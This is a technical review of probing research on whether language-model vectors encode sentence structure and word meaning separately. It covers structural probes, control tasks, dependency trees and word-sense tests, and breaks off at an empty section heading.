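# Do contextual language-model representations carry meaning and structure separately? Evidence from semantic and syntactic probing tasks

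## What does it mean for a vector to carry meaning and structure?

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from the words around them. It represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and does all further computation on these vectors. Since 2018, researchers have recovered from the same vectors both what a word means and how it connects grammatically to the rest of the sentence. It is harder to tell how separate these two kinds of information are within a vector, partly because "separate" can mean several things.

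### Vectors that depend on context

Older systems such as GloVe stored one fixed vector for each word. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the drawback with the word "play". Its nearest neighbours in GloVe included "game", "players" and "football", a mix of nouns and verbs mostly related to sport. The paper's model, ELMo, computes a new vector for "play" in every sentence. The closest match for "play" in a sentence about baseball came from another sentence about a ballplayer, while the closest match for its use in a sentence about Broadway came from one about actors and their roles.

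A contextual representation is the vector a language model computes for a word in a particular sentence at a particular layer. Each layer is a processing step that takes the vectors from the step before and produces a new vector for every word. A word in a twelve-layer model therefore has twelve contextual vectors, and a property that is easy to read from one may be hard to read from another.

Models differ in how much of the sentence goes into each vector. ELMo runs one model from left to right and another from right to left, and combines the two contexts only by joining the models' vectors end to end. It has three vectors per word, a context-free one at the bottom and one from each of its two layers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT so that every layer draws on both sides at once. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of these with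 a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals from the rest of the text. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers.

In a left-to-right model such as GPT, a word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. Such a model must give "bark" the same vector in "The bark was rough" and "The bark was loud", whereas BERT can give it different ones, because the word that settles the meaning comes later. In the left-to-right model, the difference can appear only in the vectors of later words. Early comparisons, which *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) reviews, found GPT well behind ELMo and BERT on linguistic tests, and Liu and colleagues attributed the gap to its left-to-right training. Most of the large models of 2025 and 2026 also work from left to right. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential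 syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, study one of them, DeepSeek-V3, and represent a whole sentence by averaging or concatenating the vectors of its last few tokens.

### Structure and two kinds of meaning

Syntax, or structure, is the pattern of grammatical connections among the words of a sentence, whatever those words mean. Linguists often draw it as a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word except the root to the word it depends on. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". This sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the tree connects "was" with "chef", six words earlier, and the chef is the one who has no food.

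Lexical semantics is the meaning of individual words, including the sense in use (whether "bark" is a noise or part of a tree) and the broader category a word belongs to (an oak is a kind of tree). Sentence meaning is what a whole sentence means, and researchers test it by checking whether paraphrases or translations get similar vectors. Acevedo and colleagues pair "We must carefully observe the rules" with the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care", which keeps the meaning and changes the structure. They also pair it with "We can barely see the stars", which keeps the structure and changes the meaning. They count two sentences as sharing a structure if they have the same sequence of parts of speech, a criterion they acknowledge is slightly loose. "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She read the end of the book" have the same sequence but different syntactic trees, since "with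 a knife" belongs to the verb "cut" and "of the book" to the noun "end".

Linguists have argued since the 1950s over how sharply to divide structure from meaning. Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) argues partly from the fact that English speakers accept "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical although it is nonsense, and reject "The child seems sleeping" although it is easy to understand. Chomsky concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean the same as "meaningful" (the passage is quoted in Jahn, 2002, *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously*). This position is known as the autonomy of syntax. *The Autonomy of Syntax* (Adger, 2017) defends it, claiming only that no account of meaning can replace syntax, though the two are closely tied.

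Functionalist and cognitive linguists think meaning and structure are closely tied. Ronald Langacker and Adele Goldberg hold that grammar consists of learned patterns, each pairing a form with a meaning. On Langacker's account, the sentence about green ideas sounds grammatical because it fits patterns speakers have abstracted from other sentences, and it sounds odd because the meanings clash. Language models are relevant because nobody builds either theory into them. Even if their vectors came to separate meaning from structure, that would not settle how people represent the two.

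### Two properties in two numbers

A small invented case shows how one vector can hold two properties. Suppose a model used only two numbers per word, and gave the word "bank" these vectors:

| Use of "bank" | Vector | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| River bank as subject ("The bank flooded") | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Money bank as subject ("The bank lends money") | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
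| River bank as object ("We climbed the bank") | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |

The vectors for the money bank and for the river bank as object are both at a distance of 2 from the first vector. Measured by full distance, they are therefore equally similar to it, although the money bank shares only its grammatical role and the river bank only its sense. Projection separates the two properties. Keeping only the first number of each vector gives 1, −1 and 1, which groups the uses by sense. Keeping only the second gives 1, 1 and −1, which groups them by role. Each axis is a subspace, a set of directions onto which one can project a vector. The two axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change the position along the other.

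Rotating all the points by 45 degrees, as in the last column, keeps every distance the same, but neither number stands for sense or role any more. The second number now groups the money subject with the river object, which differ in both sense and role. Both properties can still be recovered from the new numbers. Adding the two numbers and dividing by 1.41 gives the sense values, 1, −1 and 1. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by 1.41 gives the role values, 1, 1 and −1.

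Training does not generally require a model to encode each property in a single coordinate, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted sums of many coordinates. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) conjectured that syntax and word meaning occupy separate subspaces, each spanned by such directions.

### Four senses of "separately"

The claim that a model carries meaning and structure separately may mean that they lie along different directions, as in the table above. It may also mean that deleting one from the vectors leaves the other as easy to read as before, or that structure appears in one layer of the model and meaning in another. Or it may mean that the model uses them for different purposes, for instance grammatical role to choose between "is" and "are" and word sense to choose between "flooded" and "lends". None of these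 guarantees the others, as a few changes to the bank example show.

Storing sense and role along different directions does not ensure that one can be removed without the other. If river banks were always subjects and money banks always objects in a body of text, only the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would occur. The sense and role axes would still be at right angles, but the sense could be read from the second number even after the first was deleted. Erasing the sense completely would mean deleting both numbers, which would erase the role too. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) notes the same limit for BERT. It reports separate subspaces for syntax and word categories but explicitly does not claim that the two are uncorrelated.

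Sense and role can also be independent when their directions are not at right angles. Suppose the river sense adds (1, 0) and the money sense adds (−1, 0), while the subject role adds (1, 1) and the object role adds (−1, −1). The sense and role directions are then 45 degrees apart. The river bank is (2, 1) as subject and (0, −1) as object, and the money bank is (0, 1) as subject and (−2, −1) as object. Deleting the first number removes the sense and leaves the role. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) removes the role and preserves the first number minus the second, which is 1 for both river banks and −1 for both money banks.

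Independence can be one-way. Acevedo and colleagues report something like this in DeepSeek-V3, where removing sentence meaning hardly affects syntax, while removing syntax does more harm to meaning. This is perhaps the nearest counterpart in vectors to the autonomy of syntax, the view that structure does not depend on meaning, even though meaning builds on it.

A model could write a word's role into the first number at layer 3 and overwrite it with the word's sense at layer 9, so the two properties would have different layers but the same direction. They would also not be independent if computing one required the other. For example, the model may use the fact that "bark" is a verb to compute that it refers to a noise. Deleting the distinction between nouns and verbs at layer 3 would then spoil the sense at layer 9.

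The way a vector stores meaning and structure does not determine how a model uses them. A model might score the next word by adding the two numbers of the original bank vector, which would combine perpendicular directions in a single decision. It might also ignore the second number altogether. With the vectors built from directions 45 degrees apart, it could take the role from the second number for one prediction and the sense from the difference between the two numbers for another. It would then be using sense and role separately, even though both are in the same layer and their directions are not perpendicular.

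### What a probe can show

Researchers mainly find such directions with a probe, a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from another model's frozen vectors. In the procedure Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers run sentences through the language model, store the vectors from a chosen layer, pair each with a label such as "noun" or "verb", and train a classifier on the pairs. They then score the classifier on new sentences. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the coordinates for each label and picks the label with the highest total, so it would easily find sense and role in the rotated bank vectors. More complex probes add hidden layers. A structural probe applies a linear map to the vectors and compares the squared distances between words with their distances in a syntax tree.

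A high score shows that a function of that kind can extract the information, but not that the language model uses it. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained separately, and that the model's own task plays no part in the experiment once the vectors are stored. He cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' vectors. In the bank example, a probe for role would score perfectly even if the model ignored the second number in all its predictions. Comparing probes can provide evidence about directions and layers, but evidence about use requires intervening in the model itself.

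Low scores also need careful interpretation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used ELMo's vectors to predict which word each word depends on. A simple bilinear probe, which compares the vectors of two words through one matrix of weights, got 89.0% right, and a probe with two hidden layers got 93.9%. The simpler probe evidently can't extract some of the structure, but the larger one has more capacity to learn the task by itself. If the vectors still identify every word, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

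### Controls

This is why probing studies need a control to show what a probe scores without the property in question. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a typical shortcut, in which a probe may memorise that "walk" is a verb without using anything the model has computed about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag out of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could solve the task only by memorising the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

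On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags may come more from memorization than from information in ELMo's representations. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

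Another control replaces the trained model with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's context-free word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, with 31.4 points for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the random network. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, and that the probe's accuracy there must come from something the model learned.

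Random projections serve the same purpose for claims about subspaces. Coenen and colleagues trained a projection that reduced BERT's vectors from 768 numbers to 128, and classified word senses with 71.2% accuracy. A random projection of the same size gave 69.6%. Most of the information a small subspace appears to hold may therefore be present in almost any subspace of that size, and only the margin over the random projection is evidence that the information is in a particular one.

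Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to random labels because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag throughout the control task. They argue that this makes the control unlike language and rewards pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags and appeared to be the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the vectors themselves cannot help a probe predict random labels. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of words and is hard to extend to properties of whole sentences.

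Researchers have responded to these objections more by changing how they build controls than by abandoning them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts selectivity to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A control is informative only about the shortcut it imitates, and the likely shortcut here is a vector's position in a chain of reasoning. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.

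### Measures

The usual score for trees is UUAS (undirected unlabeled attachment score), the percentage of links in the correct tree that also appear in the predicted tree, ignoring their direction, their grammatical type and any punctuation. To build the predicted tree, Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, take the predicted distances between all pairs of words and compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total length. Linking each word to its neighbour, with no model, scored 48.9% on their English test sentences, so UUAS should be compared with a baseline like this rather than with zero.

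Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If the true tree distances from a word to four others are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a probe predicts 0.9, 2.5, 2.7 and 7.0, the correlation is 1 because the predictions are in the right order, even though the last one is far off. Hewitt and Manning compute the correlation for each word, average it over sentences of equal length, and then average over lengths from 5 to 50 words. This score reflects the distances between all pairs of words in a sentence, whereas UUAS depends on the closest links.

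F1 combines precision, the share of a method's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give an F1 of 0.45, well below their plain average of 0.6, so a method that answers only the easy cases cannot score well. In word-sense tests where a method gives exactly one answer for every word, precision and recall are equal, so F1 equals accuracy.

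Recall at 3 applies when a method ranks candidates. If each test case has one right answer, it is the share of cases in which that answer ranks in the top three, with first and third place counting equally. The score expected from random ranking falls as the number of candidates grows, from 30% with ten candidates to 3% with a hundred.

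## Do the vectors contain sentence structure?

A dependency tree consists of links between words, but a language model produces only one vector per word. Finding a tree in the vectors requires a rule that turns their positions into links. The rule in Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is that words close together in the tree should also be close together in some part of the vector space.

### The structural probe

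The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links away. These distances determine the tree, because a link joins two words exactly when their distance is 1. If the distances between a sentence's vectors matched its tree distances, the vectors would be enough to reconstruct the tree.

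Vectors hold much besides syntax, so their full distances are unlikely to match. The probe therefore multiplies every vector by a matrix B, the same one for all words and sentences, before it measures anything. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words, the predicted tree distance is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe computes the predicted distance between two words by subtracting one vector from the other, multiplying the difference by B, and summing the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B to shrink the average gap between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words in a sentence. The number of rows in B sets the size of the subspace the probe can use.

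Distances alone do not show which of two linked words depends on the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², matches the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. The shallower of two linked words is the head, on which the other depends.

The probes were trained and tested on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English news text with hand-annotated grammatical structure. The annotations were first converted to dependency trees. The upper half of the table shows results for the baselines, and the lower half for the best layers of the trained models.

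| Source of the distances or depths | Correct links (UUAS, %) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to its neighbour, no model | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo's context-free vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Averages of these, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| The same vectors after an untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
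| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The untrained network is the most informative baseline because it is the same size as ELMo's contextual layer and lacks only the training. Training therefore accounts for the 17 points between it and ELMo. The untrained network's trees were mostly chains of neighbouring words with a few simple changes. The depth scores are weaker evidence of structure, since context-free vectors were enough to find the root of more than half the sentences. This is presumably because many roots are verbs that are easy to recognise without context.

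Giving B more than 64 or 128 rows brought no further gain, although the vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers, so a small subspace is enough to recover most of the tree. This does not show that the subspace is free of word meaning, because nothing in the training excludes it. These results are from 2019, on models that are small by current standards, but the finding about the subspace's size has held up in later work.

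The scores also depend on the probe's training objective. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the matrix B and changed only this objective. Their version compares the total length of the correct tree with that of the shortest tree under the current distances, as some parsers do. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, it found 11.1 percentage points more of the correct links in English and scored higher than the original probe in seven of nine languages. The original probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine.

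This is because the parser only has to place linked words closer together than unlinked words, whereas the structural probe has to get every distance right. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues replaced the predicted distances with path lengths in the predicted trees, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006. A structural probe's UUAS is therefore not an upper limit on the structure a linear map can recover, and scores from probes with different objectives are not comparable.

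### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better, but they left the reason open. Coenen and colleagues offered a geometric explanation. They place the root of the tree at the origin and represent each link as a step of length 1 from the head to the dependent, perpendicular to every other step. Two words with four links between them are then four perpendicular steps apart, so by Pythagoras's theorem the square of their distance is 4.

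In "The chef chopped the onion", "chopped" is the root, "chef" and "onion" depend on it, and each article depends on its noun. With e₁ to e₄ as four perpendicular directions, the positions are:

| Word | Position | Coordinates | Squared length (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| chopped | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| chef | e₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| onion | e₂ | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| the (chef) | e₁ + e₃ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
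| the (onion) | e₂ + e₄ | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 |

Subtracting the vector for one "the" from the vector for the other gives (1, −1, 1, −1), whose squared length is 4. The path between them in the tree also has four links, going from "the" to "chef", "chopped", "onion" and the other "the". The squared distances for the other nine pairs of words also match their path lengths, and the squared length of each word's vector equals the word's depth in the tree.

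Plain distance would also work for this sentence, because its tree is a chain and five equally spaced points on a line would reproduce it. Adding "quickly" gives "chopped" a third dependent, and plain distance no longer works. "Chef" and "onion" are each at distance 1 from "chopped" and at distance 2 from each other, so "chopped" must lie exactly halfway between them. It must also lie halfway between "chef" and "quickly", which puts "onion" and "quickly" on the same point even though they are two links apart. With squared distances, "quickly" can go in a new perpendicular direction.

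Coenen and colleagues proved that no power below 2 works for every tree. With a smaller power, the directions from a word to its dependents would all have to be more than 90 degrees apart by a fixed margin, which is possible for only a limited number of dependents. At a power of 1.5, five dependents are too many. Powers above 2 work for every tree, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple description of the resulting geometry.

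The exact construction needs a new direction for every link, so a 30-word sentence needs 29 directions. A model would not have to keep track of which directions it had used, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Placing each dependent a random step away from its head therefore gives approximately the right distances.

This explains why squared distance suits trees, but not how BERT builds its vectors. If BERT-large followed the construction exactly, the average squared length of a link would be 1 for every type of relation. The measured averages ranged from about 1.2 for adverbial clauses to about 2.5 for passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten". Coenen and colleagues take these systematic differences as a sign that BERT's vectors contain something beyond the tree.

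### Directions for types of relation

An undirected tree without labels has the same links for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". The verb is linked to both nouns, and nothing marks which one is the subject. BERT does contain information about the type of relation in its attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each word's vector draws on each other word. Coenen and colleagues gave a linear classifier all the weights between two words. It was 85.8% accurate at telling whether the words were linked, and 71.9% accurate at naming the type of an existing link.

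Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, looked for relation types in the vectors. Their polar probe is again a single linear map. The distance between two words still predicts whether a link joins them, and the direction from one to the other now predicts the type of link. Training pushes links of the same type to point the same way and links of different types to sit at right angles. The probe labels a new link with the type whose centroid is most nearly in line with it. Whether the link points along that centroid or against it shows which word is the head.

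The two aims conflict to some extent. In the onion sentence, both articles have the same relation to their nouns, so e₃ and e₄ would have to be the same direction. The articles would then be at squared distance 2 instead of 4, but the four true links would still be the shortest, so the predicted tree would be correct. Two adjectives on one noun, however, would be at the same point, and the predicted tree would wrongly link them to each other. A polar probe therefore has to compromise, but on Llama-2-7B it still recovered as many links as the structural probe.

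Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on English web text and tested it on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the best layer in all three. They scored the directions by how reliably links of the same type were better aligned than links of different types, with 50% as chance. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74% and a polar probe on an untrained model 50%. The polar probe got the connection, type and head all right for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2 and 60.6% in Mistral. Its best subspace size in Llama-2 was 128 dimensions, about the same as for the structural probe.

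The untransformed vectors scored 80%, more than the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is likely because words of the same part of speech cluster together. If nouns lie in one region and articles in another, every step from noun to article points roughly the same way, so the direction may reflect word category as much as grammatical relation. Subjects and objects are a better test, since both are usually nouns that depend on verbs. In the polar probe's subspace, these two relations pointed in consistently different directions. The words of a main clause such as "The book fascinates my teacher" kept almost the same positions when the sentence gained a relative clause, which suggests that the code does not depend on a word's place in the string.

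### What the probes get wrong

A probe can get a high average score on ordinary text by relying on shortcuts, especially the fact that most links join nearby words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the structural and polar probes on 80,000 generated sentences that vary one property at a time. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separating the subject from its verb by three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. At a depth of ten in natural text, the probe did no better than the untransformed vectors.

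When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to the nearby noun as well as to the subject. This error was more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb did not agree with its subject. It was less common in BERT-large, whose vector for each word draws on the words before and after it. An earlier illustration in Hewitt's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* was more encouraging. In four sentences with a growing number of plural nouns between subject and verb, a probe on BERT-large kept the subject close to its verb. Even there, the predicted trees contained an error no parser would make, with "the" attached to a verb.

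The scores varied little with how predictable a word was from its context. This lends some support to the view that structure can be read from the vectors whatever the words mean, as in Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." The support is limited because an unexpected word still has a meaning, and Diego-Simón and colleagues cite evidence that probes do not generalize well to sentences with invented words.

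The probes could make these errors even if the models encode the missing links. They learn mostly from links between adjacent words, which may bias them towards short distances. The models may also encode trees along curved surfaces that a linear map distorts. Alternatively, the models may represent some structures poorly. The experiments do not separate these explanations. On natural text, the probes still performed much better than both the untransformed vectors and a baseline that uses only word distance.

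Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, split the structural probe's score by type of relation. They tested five models, from BERT-base and GPT-2 to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Relations with a small, fixed set of words, such as passive auxiliaries and set phrases, scored highest. Adjectives scored somewhat lower, followed by relative clauses and coordinated words. Relations that join two clauses scored lowest, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them", where "forgot" depends on "burned". Frequency does not explain the order, because adverbial clauses like the one in this example are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries.

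Two factors accounted for most of the variation. One was again the distance between the words. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. The other was the diversity of the heads, which Vigneaux and colleagues computed from the similarity of the heads' word vectors. Relations whose heads are very different words were harder to recover, even after they controlled for distance. None of these results appeared in a version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, trained on sentences with shuffled words, so they depend on word order.

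Whether a relation's heads are alike or varied affects the result, which suggests that the probe's subspace still contains information about the words themselves. If it held only structure, the variety of heads should make little difference. However, similar words share grammatical behavior as well as meaning, and the measure does not distinguish the two.

### Structure beyond the dependency tree

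A dependency tree leaves out more than labels and directions. Kennedy (2025) points out in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* that "Do you know who stole the Crown Jewels?" and "Who do you know stole the Crown Jewels?" have the same dependency tree, because the tree ignores word order. Someone who asks the second question assumes that the listener knows the thief. Generative syntax, the tradition Chomsky founded, gives such sentences different structures. Its trees contain nodes for whole phrases and for silent elements, so they have more nodes than the sentence has words. A probe that compares word vectors cannot reconstruct these trees directly.

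Kennedy trained an ordinary structural probe on dependency trees and applied it to pairs of sentences whose dependency trees are identical. Any difference in the predicted distances therefore cannot come from the trees the probe was trained to match. In "They wanted to annoy him", "they" belongs in meaning to both "wanted" and "annoy", whereas in "They seemed to annoy him" it belongs only to "annoy". On the standard generative analysis, "wanted" takes a larger clause than "seemed", with an extra layer of structure between "they" and "annoy", so Kennedy predicted a longer distance after "wanted".

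Across 33,120 sentences and eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, the distance from subject to embedded verb averaged 2.04 with verbs like "wanted" and 1.82 with verbs like "seemed", although the dependency distance is 2 in both cases. The distance from "annoy" to "him", which should not change under the theory, was 1.50 in both. "To" should also be further from the subject after "wanted", but when Kennedy examined the models one by one, only two of the eight showed a significant difference.

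Kennedy acknowledges that the result may reflect meaning rather than structure. "Wanted" gives its subject a role that "seemed" does not, and this could make the vectors differ even if they encode no extra layer of structure. She argues that one should not try to separate syntax from semantics entirely, but the ambiguity seriously limits what the result can show about whether vectors carry them separately.

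Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tried to reduce this ambiguity. They compared three kinds of question in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters:

- "What did she see him eat?", with a bare verb
- "What did she expect him to eat?", with an infinitive
- "What did she think he ate?", with a finite verb, one that carries tense

One link joins the embedded subject ("him" or "he") to its verb in all three versions. But at most layers of every model, the probe distance between them was longer in the infinitive than in the bare version, and shorter in the finite clause. The distance typically changed by 0.1 to 0.3, on a base of about 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance, but word spacing can't explain the shorter one, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both the bare and finite versions.

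Chen and Chin explain the pattern through phases, which in Chomsky's later theory are parts of a sentence that close to most further operations once they are complete. A phase boundary separates the subject from the verb in both the infinitive and the finite clause, but only the finite clause also has a larger phase that contains both subject and verb. Chen and Chin assume that words in the same phase have more similar vectors, so the larger phase makes the vectors of the subject and verb more similar. Phase theory includes no claims about vectors, or about whether this effect should outweigh that of the boundary, so the explanation is less well established than the reversal.

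Another comparison used "expect" in both sentences and changed only the clause, pairing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The infinitive again gave the longer distance in all 13 models, which rules out the choice of main verb as the cause. However, "he ate" still differs from "him to eat" in tense, case and length.

In another experiment, Chen and Chin changed the model's internal state without changing the words. At an early layer, they replaced the vector for "expect" in one sentence with the vector for a verb like "think" from another. They predicted that the embedded subject and verb would move closer together, and that the subject would move away from "what", which is now separated from it by an additional phase boundary. They predicted the opposite effects for the reverse swap. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models, and Chen and Chin have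 no explanation for why the other five did not fit.

Swaps between verbs that take the same kind of clause had no consistent effect, so merely disturbing the vector does not explain the results. But verbs that take the same kind of clause also tend to have similar meanings, and "think" differs from "expect" in both clause type and meaning. The swap therefore shows that information in the main verb's vector changes the distances between later words, but not that this information is purely structural. It also does not show whether the models use these distances when they choose words. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that probe scores did not predict grammatical performance across 32 models.

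## Do the vectors contain word and sentence meaning?

Tests of structure compare vectors with trees drawn by linguists, but tests of word meaning need a list of meanings. Most word-meaning tests use WordNet, a database that divides English words into senses, and SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked words with their WordNet senses.

### Choosing the nearest sense

Coenen and colleagues tested BERT-base with a very simple method:

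1. Run the SemCor sentences through BERT and keep the vector of each annotated word.
2. Average the vectors of all words annotated with the same sense. This average is the sense's centroid.
3. Run a new sentence through BERT and compare the vector of an ambiguous word with the centroids of that word's senses.
4. Choose the sense with the nearest centroid, or the word's commonest sense if the word does not occur in SemCor.

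With BERT's vectors, the method scored an F1 of 71.1 on a standard set of test texts, compared with 70.1 for ELMo's vectors. The control, which ignores context and always chooses a word's most common sense, scored 64.8. The control scores this high because one sense of a word usually dominates, and BERT's vectors improve on it by 6.3 points. BERT's score rose with every layer through the last.

Coenen and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the vectors. In the map for "die", 1,000 Wikipedia sentences formed separate clusters for three meanings of the word, and position within one cluster varied gradually with the number of people who died. In such maps, the senses appear to separate without labels.

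Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested whether BERT vectors group by sense in SemCor texts, which have a natural mix of common and rare senses. An algorithm grouped each word's vectors without being told how many groups to make. The groups were scored with a form of F1 that combines, for each use of a word, how much of its group has the same sense and how much of that sense is in the group. BERT-large scored 71.1, below the 73.6 from a baseline that treats every word as having a single sense. It beat the baseline only for verbs, which have the most senses, and only by 65.8 to 65.7. Adding 150 unlabelled sentences per word raised the overall score to 73.6, level with the baseline.

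The baseline is hard to beat because the words in these texts have only about two senses on average, but the result still limits what the maps can show. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation in Transformer Language Models* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a trained probe can decode from what the vectors separate on their own. The centroid test lies between the two because it trains no weights but needs labels to place the centroids.

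### Errors in the labels

Some of the errors in these tests come from the labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 language models on choosing the correct WordNet senses for 4,861 ambiguous words in context. The same answers from the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 85.4% against the benchmark's original labels, 91.8% against a 2022 revision and 95.6% against a further correction. Always choosing the most common sense scored 58.9% on the original labels and 61.6% on the latest ones.

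For the latest correction, three lexicographers reviewed 363 items on which GPT-5.5 had repeatedly disagreed with the label. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", for example, they changed the label for "study" from the activity of investigating to the written report. Selecting items this way could favour GPT-5.5, but Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the correction, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8.

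These scores are not comparable with BERT's 71.1, because the newer test leaves out words with only one sense, shows the models the definitions, and scores their answers rather than their vectors. But the newer work suggests that the older figure is too low, because SemCor also contains errors. When Philippov and colleagues had frontier models relabel SemCor and retrained three older systems on the result, the systems' scores rose by several points. Some of BERT's errors in 2019 may therefore come from centroids that mix two senses. The closest recent equivalent to the centroid test uses a small model from the same paper, which matches the vector of a word in context with the vectors of definitions. It scored 83.6 on the original benchmark, but Philippov and colleagues trained it for this task, whereas Coenen and colleagues used BERT as it was.

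Correcting labels does not settle how finely to divide a word's meaning. The lexicographers agreed only moderately on the items they reviewed, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, GPT-5.5's score rose to 98.7%.

In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in six open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With WordNet's fine senses, their average accuracy was 67.7%, rising to 71.9% when the prompt listed the possible senses. With broader senses, the figures were 74.9% and 81.0%. Many errors came from distinctions that the annotators had not made, such as between a social club and a club that acts as a decision-making body. Tests on vectors face the same difficulty, because the vectors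 for two uses of a word usually differ at least slightly, and the dictionary determines which differences count as differences in sense.

### Is there a subspace for word sense?

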